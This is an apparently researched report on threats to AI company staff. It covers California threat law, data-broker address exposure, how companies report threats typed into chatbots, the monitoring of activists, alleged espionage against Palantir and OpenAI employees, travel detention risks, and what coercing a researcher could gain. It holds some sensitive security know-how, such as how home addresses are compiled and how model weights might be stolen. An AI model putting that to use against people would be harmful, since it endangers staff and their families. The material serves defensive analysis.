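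Some people who make threats need medical care more than arrest. In California, police officers can take a person who seems dangerous because of a mental disorder to hospital for up to 72 hours of assessment, even if nobody charges him with a crime. The hospital can keep him longer only if he still meets a legal test, so he may be home within days and still angry. A security team that closes its file when he goes into hospital could miss the period when he most needs watching.

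If the police make an arrest, the district attorney decides whether to file charges. A prosecution can still end in treatment, through the diversion procedure that Moreno-Gama's lawyers considered. Few publicly known threats against AI companies have led to charges.

### What California law can do

Three Californian laws let a court act against someone who makes threats, and a fourth tells employers to prepare.

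| Tool | Who can use it | What they must prove | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal-threats law | Prosecutors | Beyond reasonable doubt, a specific threat of death or serious injury that caused lasting fear | Up to three years in prison |
| Workplace violence restraining order | An employer or a union representing its staff | By clear and convincing evidence, violence, a credible threat or harassment against an employee | Keeps the person away and bans him from having guns for up to three years |
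| Gun violence restraining order | Police, relatives, housemates, and the person's own employer, some colleagues or school | By clear and convincing evidence, a significant danger of injury with a gun that milder measures would not prevent | Bans guns and ammunition for one to five years |
| Workplace violence prevention plan | Most employers must have one | Nothing | Requires hazard checks, training, a way to report threats and a log of incidents |

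The criminal-threats law is the hardest to satisfy. The speaker must have intended his words as a threat, even if he never meant to carry it out. The words must be clear and immediate enough to suggest that he might do it. The person threatened must have been afraid, with good reason, for more than a moment. In *People v. Allen* (1995), a California appeals court ruled that 15 minutes of fear was enough, because the man who had threatened to kill the victim was armed and at large.

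A vague message often doesn't qualify as a criminal threat. The man who told an Anthropic guard that an executive was "going to be killed" did not say who would do it, so a jury could have taken his words as a prediction. If the victim wasn't frightened, prosecutors can charge only an attempted criminal threat. In *People v. Felix* (2001), a man had told his therapist that he wanted to kill his former girlfriend, and an appeal court held that this was not a criminal threat without evidence that he meant her to hear of it. The same behaviour may still be a crime under other laws, which cover stalking, false bomb reports and threats sent across state lines.

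A workplace violence restraining order is often more useful to a company than criminal charges, because the company does not have to wait for a prosecutor. A judge can grant a temporary order on a lower standard of proof, without hearing the other side, and then hold a full hearing about three weeks later. After that, police can arrest the person just for turning up at the office.

Rudeness alone does not justify a restraining order. In *Technology Credit Union v. Rafat* (2022), an appeal court overturned an order against a customer who had been aggressive and sarcastic to an employee but had not threatened violence. California made harassment a ground for these orders in 2025, so a similar customer might lose today. Judges still cannot use the orders to ban constitutionally protected speech, which includes most protest.

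A company usually can't use a restraining order against someone who makes threats anonymously, because it has to name the person on the form and someone normally has to hand them the papers. Delivering the papers is also a problem when the person's identity is known but they can't be found, as with Sam Kirchner. An order also does little to stop an attacker who expects to die or go to prison, and it can revive the anger of someone who was losing interest.

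Gun violence restraining orders are meant for people who are dangerous now but may have committed no crime. A police officer can get an emergency order at any hour, and it lasts 21 days. Judges look at recent threats and violence, and may also consider whether the person has just bought a gun. Wintemute and colleagues (2019) studied 21 Californian cases in which police or relatives sought an order because of a threatened mass shooting, and found that none of the shootings took place. The result is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and most people who make such threats probably would not carry them out anyway.

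For AI companies, the main gap is that an employer can ask for a gun order only against its own employee. If the threat comes from a stranger or a customer, the company has to persuade the police to apply. Availability also varies by state. Oklahoma, where the man with the pistol lived, and Texas, where Moreno-Gama lived, have both passed laws against such orders. Even where a court can issue one, taking away someone's guns doesn't stop them from making a petrol bomb.

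The prevention plans, required since July 2024, may do more good than any of the orders because they apply before anyone has identified an attacker. Employers must ensure that staff know how to report a threat, must not punish them for doing so, and must investigate incidents and keep the log for five years. But a company can pass an inspection with a plan that nobody reads. The law also exempts places where employees choose to work remotely, and workplaces that are closed to the public and always have fewer than 10 employees present. It therefore does little for a researcher at home or at a very small nonprofit.

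### How strangers find a home address

Moreno-Gama's alleged list of executives' apparent addresses would have taken no special skill to compile. Buying a house puts the owner's name in a public record, and court cases and political donations can make an address public. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people they don't deal with directly, combine such records with commercial data. People-search websites sell the resulting profiles cheaply, often with relatives' names.

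People used to have to ask each data broker separately to delete their data, and their address often reappeared when the broker bought a new batch. In January 2026 California opened a free website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, where a resident can send one deletion request to all registered brokers, of which there are more than 500. Since 1 August, brokers have had to check the list of requests at least every 45 days, delete the data they hold on each person, and keep deleting any new data about that person. A broker that ignores a request can be fined $200 for each day of delay.

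Its effect on safety is still hard to judge. A broker may take up to 45 days to collect a request and another 45 to carry it out, so brokers could lawfully have left a January request unfulfilled until about the end of October. So far, its clear benefit is convenience, since one form replaces hundreds and stays in effect.

The system also doesn't cover much of the information an attacker would want. Brokers can keep information from public records, the original source of many home addresses. A researcher's parents in another state can't use the platform, and deletion doesn't remove copies that a hostile person has already saved. Companies can help staff sign up and can pay someone to check what remains.

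### Threats typed into a chatbot

AI companies have a source of warnings that few other employers have, because people type threats into their products. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary that draws on the Standard's reporting, describes a case from August 2026. On a Friday afternoon, a man told Claude he had bought an AR-15, a semi-automatic rifle, and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic banned his account and, at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, told San Francisco police that he intended to kill its employees. The man told the Standard that he had been "just fucking around". By 4 September police had not arrested him and he faced no charge.

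An Anthropic spokesperson called this "our safeguards process working as intended", but the timing makes that hard to accept without more explanation. More than three days was a long time to wait if the reviewers believed him, and if they didn't, it is less obvious why the police needed his name. Focal News reports that the employee who spoke to officers was not worried for his own safety but said the company took threats seriously and wanted a record. That is a reasonable motive, since a record helps if the same man does something worse later, but it is a much lower bar for giving police his name than an emergency.

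Anthropic identified the man but refused to show police his messages, citing its own policy. This protected some of his privacy but also withheld the best evidence for his defence. Whether someone is joking depends on tone and on what came before, and the officers had only the company's summary. They could have asked a judge for a warrant to see the messages. Even with them, a prosecutor might have struggled to show that a man typing to a chatbot meant Amodei to hear about it, which was the weakness in *Felix*.

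The report about him was one of at least nine that Anthropic made to San Francisco police in 2026 about threats to its staff and offices. Five of the reports concerned conversations with Claude or customer support. In all five, the company gave police details such as names, email addresses or billing addresses, even when its own security staff doubted the threat.

In one of these cases, on 29 July, a user wrote that they were taking 20 pounds of plastic explosive to the San Francisco headquarters and would be there that afternoon. The offices happened to be closed that week. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic reported the message the next day, and an analyst told police that he did not find it credible because no attack had occurred. His reasoning was sound by then, but it could not have been used to assess the threat on the afternoon itself.

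Account bans don't seem to follow the seriousness of the threat either. The man in Oklahoma, whom security staff did believe, says that he still uses Claude and that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do" in reporting him. Leaving such an account open may be sensible, since a ban can anger the user and stops the company from seeing what he writes next. But that doesn't seem to explain why the man who said he was joking lost his account.

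Some reports lead to an arrest. About six weeks after the August messages, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*), and she faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The sheriff says she told investigators she used Claude as a diary. No conviction has been reported.

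### When companies report a chat

Brinsa criticizes Anthropic's policies rather than either report. He says they explain what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, or how serious a threat has to be. Users can't tell in advance which remarks will lead to a police visit, and outsiders can't check whether the company treats threats against its own chief executive more seriously than threats against anyone else.

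OpenAI said in 2025 that its human reviewers may refer a case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. That year, staff debated whether to report a ChatGPT user whose account had alarmed them. Company leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold of "credible and imminent" risk, and OpenAI banned the account without telling the police. Eight months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school (Mother Jones, 2026). OpenAI later said that it had loosened its criteria for referral and would now report the same account.

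The word "imminent" seems to be a large part of the problem. It suits an emergency call, but many attackers prepare for weeks or months, and for most of that time the attack isn't imminent. If companies dropped the word, they would send the police thousands of fantasies, jokes and diary entries. As a middle step, a company could have someone trained in threat assessment review a worrying account over several weeks and go to the police if the user chooses a target or starts looking for a weapon.

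American law gives AI companies a lot of discretion over whether to report threats. The Stored Communications Act, if it applies to chatbots, restricts what a provider may volunteer to the government, but it allows, without requiring, a report when the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Psychotherapists in California have a duty to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens, but courts have not clearly placed AI companies under a similar duty.

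Even so, fear of lawsuits pushes companies towards reporting users to the police. In Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters* (2026), Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, says that companies face significant liability if they stay silent and a crime follows. He adds that as the companies become more hated, they are under more pressure to "over-disclose", knowing that some of these users should never have been reported. His argument is persuasive because a missed attacker could ruin the company, while a false alarm mostly harms the user who has armed officers at the door. Publishing the number of reports each year, and how many led to a charge, would at least show how often false alarms happen.

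### Does Anthropic track activists?

In September 2026 the argument shifted from customers to protesters. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026), on the technology site Cybernews, said that the company listed activism as a "global threat". The original report, *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026), had appeared the day before in The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, and relied on three main pieces of evidence.

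The first was a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats, at a salary of $180,000 to $230,000 a year. The listed threats included activism alongside terrorism, crime and foreign states targeting AI companies. The specialist would also collect information from open sources, such as news reports and public posts.

The second was a podcast with two Anthropic security managers and the head of Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about breaking events. One manager described an executive's trip to a large city. Samdesk warned the team about an hour in advance that a protest would start earlier than planned, and the team changed the executive's route to avoid it. The other manager said he wanted security work to become "proactive and predictive".

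Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal in July that it follows worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. The Journal also reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents that the company later reported to the police.

This is good evidence that Anthropic watches protests and keeps files on some individuals, but weaker evidence that it has a single system aimed at activists. The advertisement doesn't specify what the specialist would record about an activist, and the podcast example concerned the time and place of a public event. "Pre-crime" seems to be Boguslaw's term, not the company's. Nothing in his article shows Anthropic joining activists' private groups or searching their conversations with Claude for their opinions. But because Anthropic has both a chatbot and an intelligence team,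 it could search those conversations fairly easily, and it has not publicly explained what would prevent this.

Anthropic did not answer the Prospect's request for comment. Ulaş (2026) writes in a Turkish article, *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle*, that the company rejects the claims. No detailed denial seems to be public, so the job advertisement remains the fullest account of the company's plans.

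### For and against the monitoring

The main argument for monitoring is that attackers rarely warn their targets but may reveal a fixation or a plan in public posts. An analyst would want to see posts like Moreno-Gama's about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs." Tracking protests is also sensible when protesters have chained an office door shut. Steering an executive around a crowd can prevent a scuffle without stopping anyone from protesting.

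Anthropic can point to people it was already tracking before they were involved in incidents. How much this shows depends on how many people it tracks, which it has not published. Several such people on a list of 50 would suggest good judgement, but a list of 5,000 could be expected to include some, even though most people on it would have done nothing.

The most common objection is that protest is a legal right. Common Dreams complains that Anthropic is monitoring Americans who are exercising their First Amendment rights. The First Amendment limits the government, and a company may read what people post in public. But the objection is stronger when the company sends a name to the police, because a lawful opinion can then lead to a police visit. Listing activism alongside terrorism, as the job advertisement does, makes it more likely that the company will report someone for a lawful opinion,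 even if its writer only wanted someone who could follow the news.

Critics also find the monitoring hypocritical. Anthropic spent much of 2026 in a dispute with the Pentagon, partly because it would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. Reading protest notices is far smaller in scale, but the company argued in that dispute that AI makes it cheap to watch large numbers of people, and this applies to corporate security too. The journalist Brian Merchant instead mocked the company for building a system that helps its executives avoid the public. Executives who never meet their critics may find it easier to see them all as threats.

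Monitoring costs a modest amount compared with guarding a chief executive, but it still competes with other protection for money. In September the guards at OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices authorised a strike over pay, and their union's president asked who could live in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Full-time work at that rate pays $45,760 a year, so the specialist's salary would cover the wages of four or five guards. Analysts can find a threat while it is still far away, but guards faced the man with the kerosene at OpenAI's door in April.

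For the companies, the most serious objection to monitoring is that it could lead protesters to give them fewer warnings. Protesters may know months before any analyst that a member of their group has become dangerous. They will be slower to report this if they think doing so will put the whole group on file, or send armed officers to a friend who needs a doctor. Nobody has measured this effect, and Stop AI's warning came before the reports about Anthropic.

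A company can get much of the benefit of monitoring without keeping files on activists. It can follow the time and place of protests without recording who attends, and open a file on a person only after a threat, an act of violence or signs of preparation for one. It can delete the file if nothing more happens. Activists would also need someone other than the police to call, and a promise that the company will use what they say only to prevent violence. They would have little reason to believe the promise unless someone outside the company could check that it was kept.

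## Have foreign governments followed or spied on people at AI companies?

Reading hostile posts and chatbot conversations is little help against a foreign intelligence service. Two cases that American prosecutors brought in autumn 2026 made the threat from foreign governments look more real. In one, prosecutors accuse a Russian man of stalking a software company's employees on the Russian government's orders, though the company does not train frontier models. In the other, they accuse an OpenAI engineer of bugging a conference room, but nobody has yet shown that a government was behind the alleged bugging. No court has convicted either man.

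### The man accused of following Palantir's staff

The Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) lists four charges against Igor D'iu: conspiring to act as an agent of a foreign government, acting as one without notifying the attorney general, interstate stalking, and identity document fraud. The foreign-agent charge carries up to 10 years in prison. D'iu was in custody when prosecutors announced the indictment on 18 November.

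Prosecutors did not name the company, but three people familiar with the investigation told NBC News that it was Palantir, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Russian agent charged in US with surveilling Palantir staff over Ukraine war*. Ukraine uses Palantir's software in its war with Russia, which gives Moscow a motive that wouldn't apply in the same way to OpenAI or Anthropic.

*Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the court papers in D'iu's case. Prosecutors say that his handlers recruited him on the messaging app Telegram, told him he was working for "the Motherland", and helped him cross illegally from Mexico in the summer. In his first jobs, he allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens in cafés and placed a computer near the company's staff so that his handlers could try to collect data from their devices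 remotely. The filings don't show whether they got any, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told NBC that the attempt failed.

The handlers then allegedly sent D'iu "target packages" on particular employees, including one executive, with their home addresses, relatives, careers, and "strengths and weaknesses". He knocked on doors, pretending to deliver food, to check who lived there. Investigators found that all four addresses in the handlers' messages belonged to employees. When FBI agents searched his home in October, they also found a notebook with 10 handwritten addresses and profiles of at least three workers (Maxwell, 2026, *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers*).

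On 3 September, D'iu allegedly followed a company employee for nearly 30 miles as she drove towards San Francisco. She took back roads to lose him, but he stayed behind her through illegal turns and a red light. She called emergency services and drove to a police station, where he gave up. Police traced him through the licence he had used to rent the car, and he told them he had wanted to ask her on a date.

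Such a case is hard to recognise at first. A man following a woman in a car looks like ordinary stalking to a local police officer, and there was no obvious reason to suspect the Russian government. Palantir's security footage helped, because it showed the same car outside the office on earlier days and possibly two other attempts to follow staff. An employee had also reported D'iu for behaving oddly, according to NBC.

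It's not clear whether he meant the woman to see him. A senior Justice Department official called the alleged conduct an attempt at intimidation, but the reaction of the man's handlers suggests they didn't want attention. After police contacted him, he changed his car and phone number and left California on his handlers' orders, coming back several weeks later. He may simply have been bad at following people, and he had also searched for employees' home addresses from accounts in his own name.

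D'iu received three cash payments of $15,000 each, according to the affidavit. The $45,000 total is about a year's pay for one guard at OpenAI's or Anthropic's offices, so an operation like this costs a state very little. The FBI said the case fits Russian intelligence's growing use of criminals and other "disposable agents". Such people make more mistakes than trained officers, but they know little, so a service can lose several of them without much harm.

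The alleged purpose was to collect information and to harass employees over their company's help to Ukraine, in what the federal prosecutor Craig Missakian called a state-sponsored operation to "target and harass" them. The charges don't include kidnapping, and prosecutors don't allege a plan to abduct anyone. Surveillance alone won't be enough to convict D'iu of stalking, because the federal law requires an intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate. His lawyers could argue that he only wanted information and that the woman was afraid because he was clumsy.

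### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that the device had been there for about two days. Nine days after the discovery, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that he had no authority to attend meetings in the room. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed its source code, customer data or model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

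For the safety of OpenAI's staff, the recorder may matter less than the other information Alfozan allegedly sought. According to a court filing described in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article republished by AsiaOne, he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. According to the complaint, as reported by Kanchwala (2026) in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, he had also asked a productivity tool before 28 September about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of the company's leaders.

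Alfozan could have asked about the trips for innocent reasons. He knew people in Saudi technology and was exploring jobs there, so he may have hoped to join a delegation or find out who was handling the company's Saudi business. Saudi officials would normally know who was coming to their own ministers' meetings, although an insider could have told them earlier or told them about people they had not invited. The hidden recorder makes his questions more suspicious, but prosecutors have not publicly said that he passed travel plans to anyone.

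An employee can learn where an executive will be by asking an internal AI tool, whatever his reason for asking. Companies pay to take such details off the public web, so it makes little sense to leave them open to every engineer. A company can limit itineraries to the few people who arrange or protect the trip, though this causes some inconvenience.

Prosecutors' suspicions about the Saudi government rest largely on Alfozan's contacts. A member of the royal family messaged him throughout 2025 and 2026 and repeatedly tried to recruit him to a Saudi AI venture, according to a prosecution memo described in ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Alfozan replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. After his arrest, a Saudi military official allegedly booked and paid for flights out of the United States for Alfozan's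 wife and son. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles then offered to pay Alfozan's full bail.

His lawyers said he had bought one-way family tickets for 12 October more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, because the couple planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) also reports them saying that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview in November. An offer from a foreign prince isn't evidence of spying either, since much of the industry is trying to hire AI engineers. The consulate's offer is more unusual, and Judge Alex Tse compared it to a blank cheque.

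Tse first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk but agreed on 24 November to release him. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. "The government doesn't have that." Alfozan had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He was to put up half of the $1 million bond himself, and three old friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). By early December prosecutors were trying to have the release revoked.

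The bail ruling doesn't decide Alfozan's guilt, and investigators may find more evidence. They say his computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens recorded at OpenAI throughout September, some of which may contain trade secrets. His lawyers say prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Both statements appear in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), and both could be true if nobody has established why he made the recordings. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January.

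The single charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, carries up to five years in prison and does not require any link to a foreign state. If prosecutors can prove such a link, they can bring the heavier charge of economic espionage. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of that crime for taking files about the company's AI technology to benefit China. Nobody accused Ding of following colleagues or tracking their movements.

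### Why travel adds to the danger

An executive who is threatened in San Francisco can call the police, but abroad the police may work for the government that is threatening her. If she is detained, her employer can hire a lawyer and call the embassy, but it can't force her release. Its guards may also not be allowed to carry weapons there.

The clearest example from a technology firm is Nigeria's detention of Tigran Gambaryan, an American who led financial crime compliance at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He went to Nigeria in February 2024 for talks with officials about a dispute with the company. Nigeria detained him for about eight months and prosecuted him over Binance's alleged tax and money-laundering offences, then dropped the charges. Binance said he had no power to make decisions for the company. A government that wants something from an AI company could likewise detain whichever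 employee happens to be in the country.

An exit ban puts pressure on people without jailing them. Someone under a ban can move around the country but can't leave it, and in China people sometimes learn about a ban only at the airport. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving the country while regulators reviewed its sale to Meta. Officials presented no public evidence that the founders were spies.

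China has also tried to keep its own AI specialists out of other governments' reach. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets there, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Around the same time, The Information reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports.

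The fear of detention has a precedent. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at Vancouver airport at the request of the United States. Washington said it was enforcing its sanctions laws, while Beijing called the arrest political. Nine days after the arrest, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, who had nothing to do with Huawei. It released them in September 2021, within hours of Meng's release. Whatever the motive for Meng's arrest, a company planning a trip faces the risk that its staff can be detained over a dispute they have no part in.

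Holding a researcher's passport keeps foreign police from detaining him, but it also serves the government's interests by stopping him from taking a better job abroad. It's hard to tell from outside how much China's policy is meant to protect researchers rather than keep them in the country.

Device searches are a more common risk than detention. Chinese rules in force since July 2024 set out how state security officers may inspect people's electronic devices. American border officers can search a phone without a warrant and searched about 47,000 devices in the 2024 financial year, roughly one for every 9,000 arrivals. Officers choose whom to search, so the average is a poor guide to the risk for somebody carrying an AI company's work laptop. The usual precaution is to travel with a borrowed device that has almost nothing on it. A company can also suspend the traveller's access to sensitive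 systems until she is home, so that she can truthfully say she cannot open them.

Some employers stop the trips. The American bank Wells Fargo suspended travel to China in July 2025 after the authorities there prevented one of its bankers from leaving. An AI company would lose little by banning travel to a country where it has no business. Avoiding the Gulf states would hurt its business much more, because AI companies want their money and electricity, and their rulers expect to meet the people in charge. In such cases a company may do better to send fewer people, choose those who know few secrets, and agree beforehand who will act if someone doesn't come back.

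### How the companies have responded

AI companies have hired people who used to work on espionage for the US government. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security, and it has since recruited from the CIA. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, who once led the National Security Agency, the main US electronic spying agency. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence services for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays these details from the Financial Times and also describes walled-off areas in some offices.

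Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025. Its members include David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. Former officials like him can recognise a recruitment attempt that an engineer would mistake for a flattering consultancy offer, and they know whom to call at the FBI. But they spent their careers in agencies where everyone accepted intrusive vetting. Many AI researchers come from universities, where people discuss their work with almost anyone, and they might leave if their company started to feel like an intelligence agency.

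Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI staff had warned leaders and the board that outsiders could get sensitive information too easily. Some of those warnings came before ChatGPT's release in 2022. In August 2026, before anyone found the recorder, the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on it. The company says its recent actions show that its security programme is identifying risks and responding decisively.

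Finding the recorder within about two days supports that claim, but the prosecutors' audio files weaken it. If Alfozan recorded meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, as prosecutors allege, most of the recording happened before anyone noticed.

Anthropic told investors in a filing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on its staff after they join. Companies use such filings to list many dangers that have never happened, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue, so the warning doesn't show that anyone has pressured an Anthropic employee. Anthropic also said that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more. The filing apparently doesn't give the number of cases, and an applicant with a false name could be a spy, a fraudster after a salary, or someone like the man who later threatened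 employees' children.

Watching staff for signs of espionage can also discourage them from telling the company when they are under pressure. If an official visits an engineer's parents abroad and asks about her work, she may say nothing because she expects her employer to treat her as a suspect. Staff with foreign passports have the most reason to worry, particularly after a case like Alfozan's. A company could let employees report such contacts to someone who has no say over their jobs, and help the relatives where it can.

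### Surveillance, harassment, coercion and abduction

The public cases are easier to judge when grouped by what the government, or the person suspected of helping it, did. An exit ban counts as coercion here, even though it involves no violence at first, because armed officers will confront a traveller who tries to ignore it.

| Act | Main public cases | Documented for AI staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | D'iu's alleged dossiers and address checks; Alfozan's alleged recordings and questions about travel | Yes, as untested charges and allegations; prosecutors allege state direction only in D'iu's case |
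| Harassment | D'iu's alleged pursuit of a Palantir employee | Yes, if Palantir counts as an AI company; also untested in court |
| Coercion | Nigeria's detention of Gambaryan; China's exit ban on Manus's founders | The Manus ban comes closest, but no public evidence shows that China demanded secrets |
| Abduction | None of the cases above | No |

Other cases may fit the first row. In November Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, was preparing to investigate unproven allegations that a foreign intelligence service had targeted its chief executive. The FBI's director said the agency had made 167 counterintelligence and espionage arrests since January 2025, 53% more than in the same period under the previous president. That total covers every industry, and the increase may reflect more investigators as well as more spies.

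The empty last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies and investigators have reasons to keep a kidnapping quiet while they try to get the victim back, and someone who gave in to threats would probably want nobody to know. Still, if an AI researcher vanished for weeks, colleagues would ask questions in public, so long abductions are probably easier to rule out than a quiet threat to somebody's parents.

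D'iu's alleged dossiers could have served more than one of these purposes, since a list of relatives and personal weaknesses helps someone decide what to offer a recruit or whom to threaten. Prosecutors allege neither purpose. But an employee who finds a stranger checking her address can't know what the stranger intends, so her company has to protect her family before it finds out.

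## What could an attacker gain by kidnapping or coercing a researcher?

There is no publicly known case of someone kidnapping an AI researcher for their knowledge. Considering what such a crime could achieve helps in judging the risk, as do cases from other fields in which criminals or governments have seized or killed people with rare knowledge or access. The potential gain depends largely on what the attacker wants. A login obtained by force may be useless within a day, while a captive engineer could be useful for years if she cooperated.

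### Five possible gains

An attacker might want access to a company's systems, a secret that can be written down, skilled work, a decision by someone in authority, or simply to deprive a rival of the person. (An ordinary criminal may want a ransom, which has little to do with AI.)

| Gain | Could the attacker check it? | How long would it be useful? | Easier routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | Yes, at once | Until the company cancels the access | Hacking, stolen passwords |
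| A written secret | Only by testing it, which can be expensive | Weeks to years | Hiring, conversation, hacking |
| Skilled work | Partly, because poor work is easy to disguise | While the person cooperates and their skills stay current | Hiring |
| A decision | Usually, if the result is visible | Until someone reverses it | Lawsuits, lobbying, investment |
| A rival's loss | The absence, yes; its effect, barely | Until colleagues fill the gap | Hiring the person away |

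An attacker can use a captive's access only until someone cancels it, so a captive is much less useful if the company can suspend an account within minutes of a worried call from a colleague. The most valuable thing behind a login is probably a model's weights, since whoever has them can run the model without doing any research. But a frontier model's weights are a very large file, so limiting how fast data can leave the systems that store them could slow a theft. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, included such limits in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), though the experts it consulted disagreed about how well they work. A state with good hackers can also try to steal the file from abroad without holding anyone captive.

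A written secret, such as a recipe for training a model with less computing power, is harder to check. A kidnapper can't tell whether a page of settings is right until someone trains a model with it, and a frightened person may misremember a number or make one up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen recipe is valuable only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to use it, although a thief without them could sell it.

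Some of the most valuable secrets are short enough to reveal in casual conversation, which makes them hard to protect but also makes kidnapping an odd way to get them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who worried most about human sources, particularly employees who give something away without realising it. These are opinions, not counts of thefts, but they fit a spy's incentives, because a researcher who reveals something in a friendly conversation goes back to work the next day without anyone calling the police.

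Skilled work requires the most cooperation from a captive. A researcher could deliberately run the wrong experiments for months and blame bad luck, and the captor would need another expert to notice. The researcher would also need thousands of chips and a team of colleagues. A rich company or government can usually get much better work by offering a salary. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which, if true, shows how expensive legal hiring can be.

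A forced decision is easy to observe but often easy to undo. If a chief executive cancels a project at gunpoint, the board can restart it once he is safe, and courts in most countries won't enforce a contract signed under threat. A few decisions, such as publishing a model's weights on the internet, are permanent, so these need the most protection.

An attacker who wants to slow a rival can see whether a scientist has gone, but has no good way to tell how much the rival's work has suffered. Slowing a rival is the only one of the five gains that killing the person would also provide, so limits on access help least against it.

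An attacker who could coerce a researcher could also try persuasion or hacking. RAND noted in 2024 that spies can hide that they are spies. An employee who would refuse to help a foreign government might help someone who seems to share her belief that AI companies should be more open. Threats are riskier for the attacker because the victim may report them. But RAND also warned that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten them or their family. It also described spies who ask for a small favour that breaks a rule, then threaten to expose it.

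### Do a few people hold the decisive knowledge?

Kidnapping would make the most sense if only a few researchers knew everything important. Whether they do depends largely on how much of their knowledge is tacit, because a company can't pass on skills learned through years of practice the way it can copy a document.

In the classic study, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi used the history of nuclear weapons and their designers' recollections to argue that written knowledge isn't enough to build them. They define explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols and so store or copy "by impersonal means" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Tacit knowledge passes mainly from person to person. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, they argued, nuclear weapons would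 in a qualified sense be uninvented, and later designers would have to reinvent part of the craft.

The Soviet bomb project shows that having a weapon's design on paper is very different from having the weapon. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union did not test its own until August 1949. A shortage of uranium and the time it took to build reactors caused some of the delay, so the need for tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of it.

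Tacit knowledge makes a person more valuable to an attacker than a document, but one person is less useful alone when that knowledge is spread across a large organisation. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, because he thought the weapon would be too easy to design. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent. A kidnapped designer would have known only a small part of what those thousands knew.

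A weapons programme also needs more than people. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists money, materials, processing plants, computing power and institutions able to run a huge construction project, none of which an attacker gets by kidnapping a researcher.

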